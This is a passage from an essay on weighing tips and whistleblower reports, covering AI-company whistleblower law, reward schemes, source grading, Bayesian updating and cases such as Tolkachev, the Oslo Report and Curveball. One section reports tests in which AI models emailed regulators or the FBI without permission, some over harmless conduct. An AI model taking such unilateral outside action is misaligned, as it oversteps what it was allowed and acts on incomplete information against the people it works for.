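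The department's experience with pandemic loans suggests that data miners do worse than its own investigators. More than three-quarters of the about 840 settlements and judgments it has won over those loans came from cases it started itself, though it had the advantage of seeing loan data that the public could not.

The US Justice Department pursues about 22 per cent of private suits under the False Claims Act, but people sometimes win without the government, so this share is not a success rate. Covington's *Justice Department Announces Record-Breaking False Claims Act Recoveries for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports more than $2.2 billion from suits the government had declined to join. The year's total may fall, because three judgments worth more than $2.8 billion are under appeal.

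A complaint built from public data adds less than an insider's report, because the government could have analysed the same data. If ten people run similar software on one dataset, they are likely to make the same mistakes, so their ten complaints give little more evidence than one. The same problem would arise if people used AI to search Chinese tenders or satellite images and sent the results to an intelligence service.

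Officials and courts are trying to filter the large volume of claims. The Justice Department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints* invites data miners to explain how they validate their findings, and promises priority to those with sound methods. On 17 August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of an outsider's suit because it lacked specific facts, according to Mondaq's *Seventh Circuit Outlines Potential Path To Dismissal Of Outsiders’ Qui Tam Actions* (2026). The court said outsiders could still bring such suits if they had a factual basis.

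Stricter filtering can also discourage people with good information. Grassley (2026), the senator who led the strengthening of the law in 1986, complained to the department that it had reportedly dismissed 25 suits in 2025 over the objections of the people who brought them, up from about six a year previously. He warned that an agency might withhold support from a suit because it was embarrassed to have missed the fraud. Although 25 is small beside 1,297 new filings, even a small chance of dismissal may deter people who would risk their careers by filing.

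### Protection for people inside AI companies

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses his case to argue that ordinary whistleblower law fails AI workers because it protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks AI workers fear are legal.

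That is true of some laws but not all. The table compares the main rules that might protect someone at an AI company.

| Rule | Who it protects | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| EU whistleblower directive | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of the AI Act, since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risk, or breaches of SB 53 |
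| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees generally | Breaches of any law |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Breaches of law, or substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Employees, former employees and contractors of AI companies | AI security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or failure to deal with a specific danger |

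California's AI law is the narrowest of these. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes this to late amendments. The law protects a safety researcher at a large developer who reports a legal but dangerous model, but an engineer who maintains the training cluster there would have to show that the company had broken a law. New York's general employment law, which is older than its AI law, would protect both. Illinois has protected reports of public dangers in the same way since January 2025.

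The European AI Office opened an encrypted tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. California requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. From 2027, its attorney general must publish annual summaries of employees' reports, which should provide the first official figures on AI tips.

Congress has passed no equivalent. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried to pass it in the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) describes a House package that would, for three years, override state laws on how companies build AI models, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. California's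 protection for safety staff is part of its frontier law, so the package might override that too, depending on the final wording.

### The case for paying for AI tips

Protection only reduces what a whistleblower loses. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (March 2026), Beri and Baker proposed that governments also offer money, through a dedicated office that collects and investigates tips about AI companies. They drew 30 cases at random from lists of well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, and recorded what moved each person to act and what happened afterwards.

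At least 90 per cent of the whistleblowers were insiders. At least 87 per cent seemed to have some moral motive, though at least a third also held a grudge. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 per cent, and whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half. Half first reported the problem inside their organisation, but more than 80 per cent eventually went outside it.

Beri and Baker conclude that an AI office should pay whistleblowers a share of any fine, accept anonymous tips, protect people from reprisals, and advise those who are unsure whether they have seen a breach. They also suggest special visas for foreigners who report violations such as chip smuggling. They start from the SEC's share of 10 to 30 per cent but would go higher where fines are small, because AI workers give up unusually well-paid careers. New York's maximum fine for a first offence, for example, is $1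 million, so a 30 per cent share would be $300,000, far less than the equity Kokotajlo had put at risk.

Rewards can attract false tips. Beri and Baker argue that the number of false tips matters less than how often they succeed, because a company that expects a fine whether or not it obeys the law has little reason to obey. This argument holds only if the office can tell good tips from bad. Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC's team has 30 to 50 people, which works out to 540 to 900 tips per person at 27,000 tips a year.

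Their sample cannot show how many tips are true, because it contains only whistleblowers whose reports succeeded. It also favours famous cases, which probably explains why only 13 per cent sought anonymity. The evidence for retaliation is more convincing, since an office that hears from frightened people needs to offer them something whether the true rate of retaliation is 40 per cent or 60 per cent.

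### Tips from AI models

An AI model with access to email can send a report itself. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 acted as an assistant at a fictional drug company. The testers had told it to act boldly in service of its values. When it found files suggesting that the company had falsified a clinical trial, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration and copied the SEC, without asking anyone. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could go wrong if a model had incomplete or misleading information.

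Other tests suggest that it would. Earlier in 2025 the company Andon Labs had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet run a simulated vending machine business. When a $2 daily fee kept leaving its account after it decided to close the business, the model tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. In October 2025 Anthropic researchers tested 14 models from several companies and found that some tried to report conduct that the scenario made plainly harmless, such as a company dumping clean water into the sea.

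In November 2025, Kushal Agrawal and colleagues studied more systematically how AI models report misconduct, using a range of staged cases. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Models reported much more often when told to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated or they had a clear alternative procedure. A model's report may therefore depend as much on its instructions as on what the company did. The model also sees only the files it is given, and can't ring a colleague to check whether they are genuine.

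Anthropic's guidelines for Claude, published in January 2026, say that Claude should for now basically rule out reporting to outsiders without permission, because its judgement is not yet good enough and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. Claude may still raise objections with the people it works for, or refuse to continue. A model may not always follow its guidelines, and other companies' models may have different ones.

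### Why people in classified programmes rarely have a lawful route

Whistleblower law gives the least protection in the most secret programmes. An American intelligence employee can report a serious breach of the law to an inspector general, and through that office to the congressional intelligence committees, but the statute excludes differences of opinion about policy. Most secret military AI is lawful, so an engineer who thought a targeting system was dangerously unreliable might have nothing to report under the statute. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 offers no public-interest defence, and the EU's whistleblower directive does not override the rules on classified information.

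None of these laws lets an insider tell another country, so the people foreign governments most want to hear from have almost no lawful way to tell them, even if their own state is breaking a treaty. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist in the Soviet and then Russian chemical weapons programme, helped reveal in a Moscow newspaper in 1992 that the programme had kept developing new nerve agents. Russian authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets and did not drop the case until 1994.

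People who take the unlawful route have to hide who they are, and this makes them hard to believe.

### Adolf Tolkachev's approaches to the CIA

One evening in January 1977, Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer who designed radar for Soviet military aircraft, walked up to the CIA's Moscow chief at a petrol station used by diplomats. He asked whether the chief was American and left a note on the car seat. The note proposed a confidential meeting but gave no name or job. Royden (2003) used the CIA's files to describe what happened next in *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky*.

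CIA headquarters decided not to answer. The KGB, the Soviet security service, regularly sent false volunteers to identify CIA officers, have them expelled and learn how they worked. Nothing in the note set this volunteer apart from them. Cyrus Vance, the incoming secretary of state, was also about to visit Moscow, and Washington did not want a spy scandal.

Tolkachev tried again on 3 February, and again two weeks later with a third note saying he understood the fear of a provocation. The Moscow chief, impressed by his persistence, asked headquarters for permission to reply, but it refused. In May Tolkachev banged on the chief's car, and the chief ignored him.

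In December he gave another letter to a man he had seen getting out of a car with American plates, this time including two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. Gardner Hathaway, the new Moscow chief, urged headquarters to respond, and it provisionally agreed while analysts examined the pages. The analysts found the material very interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, which was apparently the standard for taking the risk. The Soviets had also just expelled an American official, so in January 1978 headquarters refused again.

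Then the Pentagon happened to send the CIA a memo asking for intelligence on Soviet aircraft electronics. The memo made Tolkachev's information worth a greater risk, though it made him no more likely to be genuine. On 16 February he approached Hathaway with more material and explained, "I'm afraid for security reasons to put down on paper much about myself". Without those details, he added, the Americans were afraid to contact him. He had written down all but two digits of his telephone number, and he showed the last two on pieces of plywood at a bus stop. Hathaway's wife drove past and read them.

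This time headquarters agreed to a call, but Tolkachev's wife answered the phone twice and the CIA officer hung up. On 1 March Tolkachev handed over 11 handwritten pages with his name, address and employer, and wrote that he would give up if nobody replied. The CIA reached him four days later, almost 14 months after his first note.

In March 1979 a senior military official reported that all of Tolkachev's information agreed with what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted messages, and that much of it was new. Military analysts later said that it had saved them up to five years of research. Tolkachev went on spying until 1985, when the KGB arrested him after a former CIA officer had betrayed him. The Soviet Union executed him the following year.

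Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel whose reports helped the United States during the Cuban missile crisis, had similar trouble in 1960, when he gave letters to two American students and to British and Canadian businessmen over several months before anyone put him in touch with Western intelligence. Both men are known because they kept trying. If Tolkachev had stopped in May 1977, the CIA would have had three unsigned notes and probably no way to identify their author.

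## Judging how far to believe a tip

The CIA could not tell from Adolf Tolkachev's first note, in January 1977, whether he was a Soviet engineer or a KGB plant, because either could have written it. The typed pages on aircraft electronics that he handed over in December were better evidence, since the KGB would have had to give away real technical information to fake them. Much of judging a tip is comparing how likely the report would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Both depend on who brought the report and what is in it.

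### The person

An officer needs to know how the person learned each part of the story, whether by seeing it, reading it, hearing it from a colleague or working it out. A source's access to the facts often varies within a single report. An engineer who maintains a computing cluster may know exactly how many chips it holds but have heard only gossip about what the model is for. A single rating for the whole report would overstate the reliability of the gossip or understate that of the chip count.

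People can also see something important and misunderstand it. R. V. Jones, the scientist who judged the Oslo letters of 1939 genuine, wrote in *The Scientific Intelligencer* that trained scientists and engineers are rare among secret agents but of outstanding value, and that part of the skill is using agents without such training. One way is to ask them for things they can observe, such as the label on a crate, and leave the interpretation to others.

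Intelligence officers traditionally sort sources' motives into money, ideology, compromise (blackmail or similar pressure) and ego. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026) adds that many people who work on AI are conflicted about it, and that some care more about its dangers than about which country leads. Mulligan, a former CIA officer at the research organisation RAND, was writing in the CIA's own journal. A source worried about AI's dangers may have little reason to lie, but could easily read an ambiguous memo as proof that those fears are right.

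A report made from a bad motive can still be true. A grudge gives someone a reason to lie, but also a reason to reveal a truth that a contented colleague would keep quiet. At least a third of the successful whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied held a grudge. Arthur Owens spied for German intelligence but told the British about it in September 1938, according to *Arthur Graham Owens*. In August 1939, the month he took his girlfriend to Hamburg to meet his German controller, his estranged wife wrote to his German contact and denounced him as a British spy. A German officer could easily have dismissed her letter as spite, but it was accurate. German intelligence kept using Owens after the war began, and the British sent false reports through him.

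A new source has no record to check, and even a good record can mislead, because the source may be a controlled one, a supposed volunteer whom the other side secretly directs. The service that runs a controlled source has to let some true information through, or nobody will believe the false part. In *The Oslo Report 1939*, a close study of the Oslo letters, Sterrenburg, a consultant to defence and technology companies, writes that this true information has to be new to the other side and easy to confirm, but its loss must not seriously hurt the side giving it away, so the secrets tend to be rather bland.

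Even an important secret can be safe to reveal if it arrives too late to use. On 6 June 1944 British officers let Juan Pujol, a double agent whom Germany took for one of its best spies, radio a warning that the invasion of Normandy was under way. The warning came too late to help German commanders, but it strengthened their trust in him. Three days later he told them that Normandy was a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. An officer should therefore give little credit for true items that the other side could safely reveal, however many there are.

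Mulligan thinks that most walk-ins are deranged, make up their information, are controlled by another service or are otherwise unhelpful, but that many of the most valuable agents also began as walk-ins. He gives no figures for either group.

### The content

Suppose an engineer tells a regulator that a company has trained a large model without reporting it. The regulator has almost nothing to check. If the engineer adds that about 37,000 H100 chips ran at a named site from March to May, the regulator can work out that the site should have drawn some 50 megawatts day and night for three months, and can ask the utility whether it did. Details like these make a false claim easier to disprove, though they don't show that a claim is true.

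A tip's agreement with public information is weak evidence that it is true, because someone inventing a tip can read the same news. Anyone who had read The Information's December 2025 story, for example, could invent a plausible tip about DeepSeek and smuggled Blackwell chips. Agreement with secret information is much stronger evidence. Tolkachev's material matched photographs and intercepted messages that an ordinary fabricator would never have seen.

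A report that contradicts expert opinion may still be right. In *Scientific Intelligence*, a lecture on his wartime work, Jones (1947) described how he deduced in June 1940 that German bombers were finding their targets by following radio beams. An authority on radio waves replied that such a beam could not bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over England. That opinion nearly led officials to cancel a search flight, but on 21 June the aircraft found the beams on the expected frequencies and in the expected place. Jones concluded that an expert is one more source, who reports on the laws of nature and can be wrong. When an expert and a tip disagree, the officer should recheck both.

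### Grading the source and the information

Intelligence services often shorten these judgements to a letter and a number. The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed the system during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) lists the labels the US Army used at the time.

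| Letter | Source | Number | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A possibly true report from a usually reliable source is rated B3. ETURWG, a working group on representing uncertainty, reproduces NATO wording that requires officers to judge the letter, for the source, and the number, for the information, independently. They give a 5 to information that contradicts earlier reports or departs markedly from a target's established behaviour, and a 6 to new information they cannot compare with anything.

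These rules suit routine reporting better than a first warning. A stranger's report of an unknown programme is graded F6, which means only that nobody can judge it yet. Because F and 6 come last on their scales, a hurried reader may take them for the worst grades. The report might instead get a 5 if the state has always appeared to keep its promises, but a state that hides a programme takes care to keep up that appearance. Circular reporting, on the other hand, can earn a 1, the top mark. NATO's older definition requires the confirming information to come from a different origin, but officers may be unable to trace where it came from.

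In practice, officers rarely use the two scales independently. Samet cites Baker, McKendry and Mace's study of an Army field exercise, in which 87 per cent of the grades were matching pairs such as A1, B2 and C3, and 74 per cent were B2. Some matching is reasonable, since reliable sources are right more often, but readers learn very little from a grade given to three reports in four. In a follow-up, officers on an intelligence course differed from their instructors' answers about 15 per cent of the time on the letter and 49 per cent on the number. A flow chart of simple questions did not help.

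Samet then tested how officers read the grades by showing 37 Army captains 100 pairs of graded reports and asking which report in each pair was more likely to be true. He also asked them to put a probability on each grade. About a quarter treated the letter and the number as independent, and the rest assumed that one largely followed from the other. The number influenced them much more than the letter. Each captain's probabilities were fairly stable when Samet repeated the exercise two weeks later, but they varied widely between captains, so the officer who writes B3 and the officer who reads it may have quite different probabilities in mind. In about a third of cases, a captain's own probabilities did not match his choice between two reports. The full group probably did worse, because Samet had already excluded 12 of the 49 officers who completed both sessions for giving some incoherent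 answers.

Ordinary words for likelihood cause similar problems. In 1951 the CIA's Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was "a serious possibility". Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Analysts seem to judge a grade about as consistently when its letter and number clash, as in A5, as when they match. David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues reported in 2023 that clashing grades produced less consistent judgments, but a 2025 study by Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, including Mandel, did not find this. They had 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public judge the same grades twice, and used a different measure of error. Partly mismatched grades such as A3 produced the most consistent answers, and matching grades did no better than clashing ones. The 2023 data showed a similar pattern when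 the team rescored them, so the original result probably came from the scoring. The analysts and the public behaved much alike. Participants saw only the grades, however, and an officer who also had the report might use them differently.

Samet recommended replacing the two ratings with a single number for the likelihood that a report is true, taking account of the source's measured record. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) proposes a related formal procedure that starts with the credibility of the information and adjusts it for the reliability of the source. Irwin and Mandel had earlier suggested a standard list of questions for analysts. Any of these would probably make judgements easier to compare, but an officer who has to write down a probability also needs a sound way of reaching it.

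### Updating a belief with numbers

The basic rule comes from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English minister:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how likely the claim was before the tip arrived, and the posterior odds measure how likely it is afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the chance of receiving this report if the claim is true, divided by the chance of receiving it if the claim is false.

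If a claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true, the odds are 1 to 99. A tip that is ten times likelier when the claim is true raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. Many people expect a higher figure, but counting cases shows why it is so low. Say 100 of 10,000 companies have trained a model they should have reported, and tips arise about 5 per cent of those 100 and 0.5 per cent of the other 9,900. The regulator then receives 5 true tips and about 50 false ones, so about 9 per cent of the tips are true.

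If a second, independent report is just as strong, the odds become 100 to 99, a chance of about 50 per cent. If the second person is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 9 per cent. The probability assigned before any reports arrived matters just as much.

| Chance before any tip | After one tip | After a second, independent tip | After a second tip that repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|
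| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 53% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 91% |

Officers seldom know for certain whether two sources are independent. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that the first engineer's story would spread and come back through a second person whether or not it was true. The second report then multiplies the odds that the story is true by about 1.8 instead of 10. After both reports, the chance that it is true is about 15 per cent instead of 50. A small risk of repetition matters this much because genuine independent tips are also rare.

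The rule also shows that an unlikely claim can remain unlikely even when it comes from a good source. Suppose a source rated B ("usually reliable") would report a hidden programme 80 per cent of the time when there is one, and 20 per cent of the time when there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the source's report raises the probability of a claim from 1 per cent to only about 4 per cent. A reader who saw the B might assume that the report was probably true.

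A false report can be an honest mistake, an invention or a plant, and the officer has to add up the chances of all three. If a rival would gain from making a government believe in a programme, perhaps because the government would waste money responding, a plant is more likely, so the same report from the same person has a lower likelihood ratio.

All the starting figures in these examples are invented, and in real cases they would be partly guesswork. The prior should come from a base rate, the share of similar claims that have turned out to be true. The public record on undeclared AI programmes is too thin to supply one, and the rate would depend on whether "similar" meant all AI companies or only those with 10,000 chips. The financial regulator's awards can't be used instead, because they count successful cases, not true tips. If the prior could be anywhere from 0.1 to 10 per cent, and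 the likelihood ratio anywhere from 3 to 30, the result could be anywhere from 0.3 to 77 per cent, so reporting "9 per cent" would be misleading. The calculation can still help two officers who disagree to see whether they differ about the prior, the person or the independence of the sources, and to look for evidence on that point.

### Why detail is so persuasive

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, which can't be right, because whenever both events happen, a suspension happens. The invasion made the story easier to believe by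 giving a reason for the suspension.

Tips affect officers in the same way. If a story contains five details, each with a 90 per cent chance of being right if the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are right is only 59 per cent. An officer who grows more confident with each unchecked detail is making a mistake, unless the details would have been hard for a liar to obtain. For example, a server's serial number that matches the manufacturer's secret records is strong evidence that someone had access to the server or its papers, whereas a description of tense faces in a meeting room is easy to make up.

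Watching how the person tells the story does not help much either. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo pooled decades of experiments in 2006 and found that people could tell lies from truths about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

### The Oslo Report

The Oslo Report is the standard example of a true tip that looked false. In early November 1939 the British naval attaché in Oslo received a letter offering information on German weapons. If the British wanted it, the BBC was to open a German news broadcast with "Hullo, hier ist London". The BBC did, and a package followed. According to *Who was the Oslo person?*, which reproduces passages from a later book by Jones, the head of MI6's air section put it on Jones's desk with the words "Here is a present for you!" The package held several typed pages in German and a small box containing an electronic tube for a fuse.

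The typed pages covered an improbable range of weapons, and the quality varied greatly. Sterrenburg compared each item with what historians now know.

| Subject | What the author wrote | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Ju 88 bomber | Probably 5,000 produced a month | Fewer than 50 available that autumn, and about 15,000 built in the whole war |
| Aircraft carrier | Called *Franken*, ready by April 1940 | Called *Graf Zeppelin*, and never finished |
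| Radar | One type already detecting aircraft at 120 km, another in preparation on a 50 cm wavelength | Both existed, though the second measured range differently |
| Range-finding for bombers | The aircraft sends back a radio signal from the ground | Correct, and in use experimentally from autumn 1940 |
| Rocket | 80 cm across, gyroscopes on board, hard to keep straight | Close to a test version of the later V-2, but with no mention of liquid fuel |
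| Torpedoes | One steers itself towards a ship's noise, another has a magnetic fuse | Both became real weapons, but the radio steering he described did not |
| Proximity fuse | Explodes a shell as it passes an aircraft | Germany experimented but never put one into service |

The sceptics had good reasons. Jones recalled in his lecture that many argued one man could not have known about so many developments, so the package had to be a German plant. The author also opened with two of his worst items, on bomber production and an aircraft carrier. Sterrenburg works out that the claimed bomber production would have required more than 12,000 newly trained aircrew a month. The carrier's name was public knowledge, since Germany had launched the ship with great publicity in December 1938, with *Graf Zeppelin* in giant letters on the hull. The author correctly wrote that the bomber could attack in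 a dive, but anyone it attacked would soon have seen that, so the detail looked like typical bait.

The radar passages are the best evidence that the Oslo report was not a plant. British officials regarded their own radar as one of their greatest secrets, and the Oslo author told them that Germany had radar too, what its range was, how to find its wavelength and how to jam it. Sterrenburg asks readers to imagine a British scientist sending Germany the same facts about Britain's coastal radar, and argues that no service would give this away as bait. He thinks this rules out a plant completely, which goes slightly too far, because Jones allowed in a 1940 report that the Germans might have wanted Britain to think they were as advanced as the British when they were not. But a bluff of that kind would hardly have needed jamming instructions, and it became very implausible little more than a month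 after the package arrived, when a British radar specialist climbed the wreck of the German warship *Graf Spee* off South America and found radar equipment on it.

Jones also gave weight to the sender giving the tube for free and never trying to exploit the contact. Someone running a controlled source would normally want to keep in touch to pass on false information later.

Some of the mistakes that the doubters took as evidence of a plant suggest a genuine source instead. The letters got the name of Germany's aircraft carrier wrong, which a deception officer could have looked up in a newspaper. Jones learned in the 1950s that Hans Ferdinand Mayer, who directed a research laboratory at Siemens, had written them. Mayer knew electronics at first hand and much of the rest by hearsay. His code names also fit a source at Siemens. According to *Who was the Oslo person?*, a German specialist later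 told Jones that the "FZ" in them was an internal Siemens label, not a military one, though nobody in London could have known that in 1939. The errors were good reason to distrust Mayer's bomber figures, but much weaker reason to doubt his honesty.

Jones used the letters as a list of predictions. When the British learned of a German bombing aid called the Y Apparatus, he guessed that it used the range-finding method described in the letters. By his account, this gave the British several months' warning, and the first time the Germans relied on the device to mark targets, they found it jammed.

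The letters had also named Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, as a test site. In 1943 an aerial photograph showed a large rocket there, but some British experts thought such a rocket impractical and called it a hoax. Jones reasoned that a successful hoax would bring British bombers down on Peenemünde, so the Germans would stage one there only if the site didn't matter. He then found a circular from a clerk in the German air ministry about applying for petrol coupons. It listed experimental stations, apparently in order of importance, and Peenemünde was above some that the British knew to be important. The clerk didn't know the British would read the list, so had no reason to falsify it. British bombers attacked the site that August.

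Most of this story comes from Jones, and he told it selectively. Sterrenburg points out that Jones mentioned the dive-bomber but left out the absurd production figures and the wrong carrier. Goodchild (2013) argues in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence* that the history of wartime scientific intelligence has relied almost entirely on Jones's own memories. Jones called the letters probably the best single report from any source during the war, but their value is open to dispute. Sterrenburg thinks that even if the British had believed every correct item at once, they could have done little more than stay alert, because they still needed the radio frequencies to build most countermeasures. The Y Apparatus is the clearest exception, but Germany introduced two other bombing aids before it, and the letters mentioned neither.

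### Whether AI makes false tips cheaper

Inventing a convincing false tip used to take skill, because a fabricator had to build a believable career, keep the story consistent through months of questioning and explain why there were no documents. Mulligan argues that language models make this much easier. An official with a plausible job title and a need for money could enter colleagues' names, the structure of the office and past reports, and get as many credible stories as they wanted. Anyone can now make convincing fake photographs and papers, which in his account used to require an intelligence service's help.

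The argument is plausible, and an example with invented figures shows how much it could matter. Suppose 40 per cent of honest tipsters bring a supporting document, and only 2 per cent of fabricators used to produce a convincing fake. A document then multiplied the odds that a tip was true by 20, which raised a tip with a 1 per cent chance of being true to about 17 per cent. If 20 per cent of fabricators can now produce a convincing fake, a document only doubles the odds, and the same tip reaches about 2 per cent. Honest tipsters also lose, because their genuine documents become less persuasive. Mulligan does not measure how often fabricators use AI. He writes that agents "may already be" doing so and describes his article as being about what intelligence officers ought to do.

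He also thinks that AI will make human sources more valuable. If a rival state generates ten fake telephone calls for every real one, an eavesdropper can no longer tell which to believe, but an agent in the right office might know which calls took place. Cheap satellite images and analysis software will also give every country similar technical intelligence, so secrets that only people can supply, such as what leaders intend, will matter more. The columnist David Ignatius, whom Mulligan quotes, has stressed that human sources are becoming harder to run, because cameras and stored data let a security service reconstruct an officer's movements long after a meeting. Both could be right, in which case good human sources would become more valuable because they were scarcer.

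Mulligan's argument is strongest for agents whom a service already knows. An officer who has met someone for years can compare new claims with old ones and ask unexpected questions. A regulator who receives a stranger's message can do neither, and strangers are the most likely to send tips about AI companies. If regulators receive many convincing false tips written by AI, they may have to rely less on what strangers send and more on what they can check themselves.

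Mulligan suggests using AI for screening too. He cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in the laboratory by analysing their faces, and concedes that it would be less accurate in the field. If 50 of every 1,000 walk-ins were genuine, a system with 98 per cent accuracy would accept 49 of them, along with 19 people who were not. At 75 per cent, it would accept about 38 genuine walk-ins and 238 others, and turn away 12 people with real secrets. The system would also accept anyone who sincerely believed a false story, because they would not be lying.

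He proposes that an AI system could handle a walk-in's first conversation, so that officers avoid contact with dangerous people. That could work well for visitors who are plainly confused, but Tolkachev would have been a harder case. A program that judged him by his early unsigned notes would probably have reached the same conclusion as CIA headquarters.

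## Curveball: how one false source shaped a government's judgement

The CIA ignored Adolf Tolkachev, a genuine source, for more than a year. American intelligence made the opposite mistake when it believed Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi whom German and American officials codenamed Curveball. Janabi sought asylum in Germany and said that Iraq was making biological weapons in laboratories mounted on trailers. His reports became the main basis for an official judgement that Iraq had such weapons, and then part of the public case for invading it in March 2003. Search teams found no mobile laboratories, and he later admitted that he had made them up.

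The fullest account is the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a bipartisan panel that President George W. Bush appointed. The panel read secret files and interviewed the officials involved, but had no mandate to examine how politicians used the intelligence. The *Case Study* omits most of the CIA officers' names, but Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, supplies several from memoirs and other published sources.

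### A source the Americans could not question

Janabi arrived in Munich from North Africa in November 1999. His asylum claim led to interviews with the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service. He said that Iraq had several mobile production units, that one had been working since 1997, and that he had been present in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers.

The BND shared its notes with the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, which sent 95 reports from Janabi to other American agencies between January 2000 and September 2001. He had spoken in English and Arabic, the Germans had translated his words into German, and the Americans then translated them into English. The Senate Intelligence Committee's July 2004 report listed this repeated translation among the problems with his information, according to Prados.

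The Germans would not let the Americans question Janabi. They said he disliked Americans, and said several times that he spoke no English. In May 2000 they allowed one meeting, at which a Pentagon officer working at the CIA tried to find out whether Janabi had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one. The results were inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Janabi spoke excellent English and seemed to have a hangover. The officer worried that he might be an alcoholic, and the CIA's weapons analysts knew of that concern. Janabi's English should have worried them more, because it meant that one of the German reasons for keeping the Americans away was false.

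Nobody in Washington established who Curveball was. The DIA's human-intelligence branch told the WMD Commission that it was only a "conduit", and that analysts were responsible for deciding whether to believe him. Analysts at the CIA's weapons centre compared his story with earlier intelligence and found it plausible. They could judge whether the laboratories he described would work, but this could not show that he had ever seen one. CIA operations officers routinely assess sources they cannot meet, so lack of access did not excuse the DIA from trying to assess him.

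According to DefenceTalk's *Defector admits fabricating crucial Iraq WMD intel report*, Janabi has said that the BND confronted him with his former boss, who denied his story. Janabi says he then backed down, but the Germans went on taking him seriously. This account rests on his word alone. If it is true, the Germans had already made the most useful check on him and ignored the result.

### The wall across the road

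Janabi said the trailers drove in and out of a site called Djerf al-Naddaf. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services pointed out that satellite images showed a wall across the trailers' route. Someone who had worked there should have known about the wall. American analysts suggested that Iraq might have put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. They had some basis for this, because information from 1998 indicated that the Iraqis had broken and rebuilt part of the wall. But a removable wall would have shown only that his story was possible.

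United Nations inspectors visited the site on 9 February 2003, more than five weeks before the invasion. They found a permanent wall and no evidence to support Curveball's account. The CIA did not withdraw his reports until May 2004.

Analysts explained away other missing evidence in the same way. When another source described a mobile facility near Baghdad and satellite images showed nothing there, they assumed that Iraq had hidden it. In September 2001 the CIA told the defence secretary that years of "fruitless searches" by UN inspectors indicated that the units were well hidden. The WMD Commission saw no sign that the analysts had considered that the searches might have failed because the units did not exist. If a search could have found a laboratory but didn't, the odds that one exists are lower, even if only slightly.

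Meanwhile the official language grew more confident. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but said they could not confirm it. In October 2001 the CIA's weapons centre judged that Iraq was still producing at least three agents. By September 2002 George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, told senators "we know" that Iraq could make such agents in mobile units. Most of the additional reporting on mobile laboratories in those two years came from Janabi.

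### Four sources that amounted to one

In October 2002 the intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons. They said with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, while earlier estimates had said it could have them. A senator had requested the document on 9 September, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks instead of the usual several months. It attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to multiple sources. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, described four of these sources to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003.

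| Powell's description | Reports on mobile laboratories | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A chemical engineer who had seen production (Janabi) | 95 | The CIA and DIA withdrew them all as fabricated in May 2004 |
| A civil engineer in a position to know | 1 | The man contradicted his own report in October 2003 |
| A source in a position to know | 1 | The CIA later discovered that the information was not his own |
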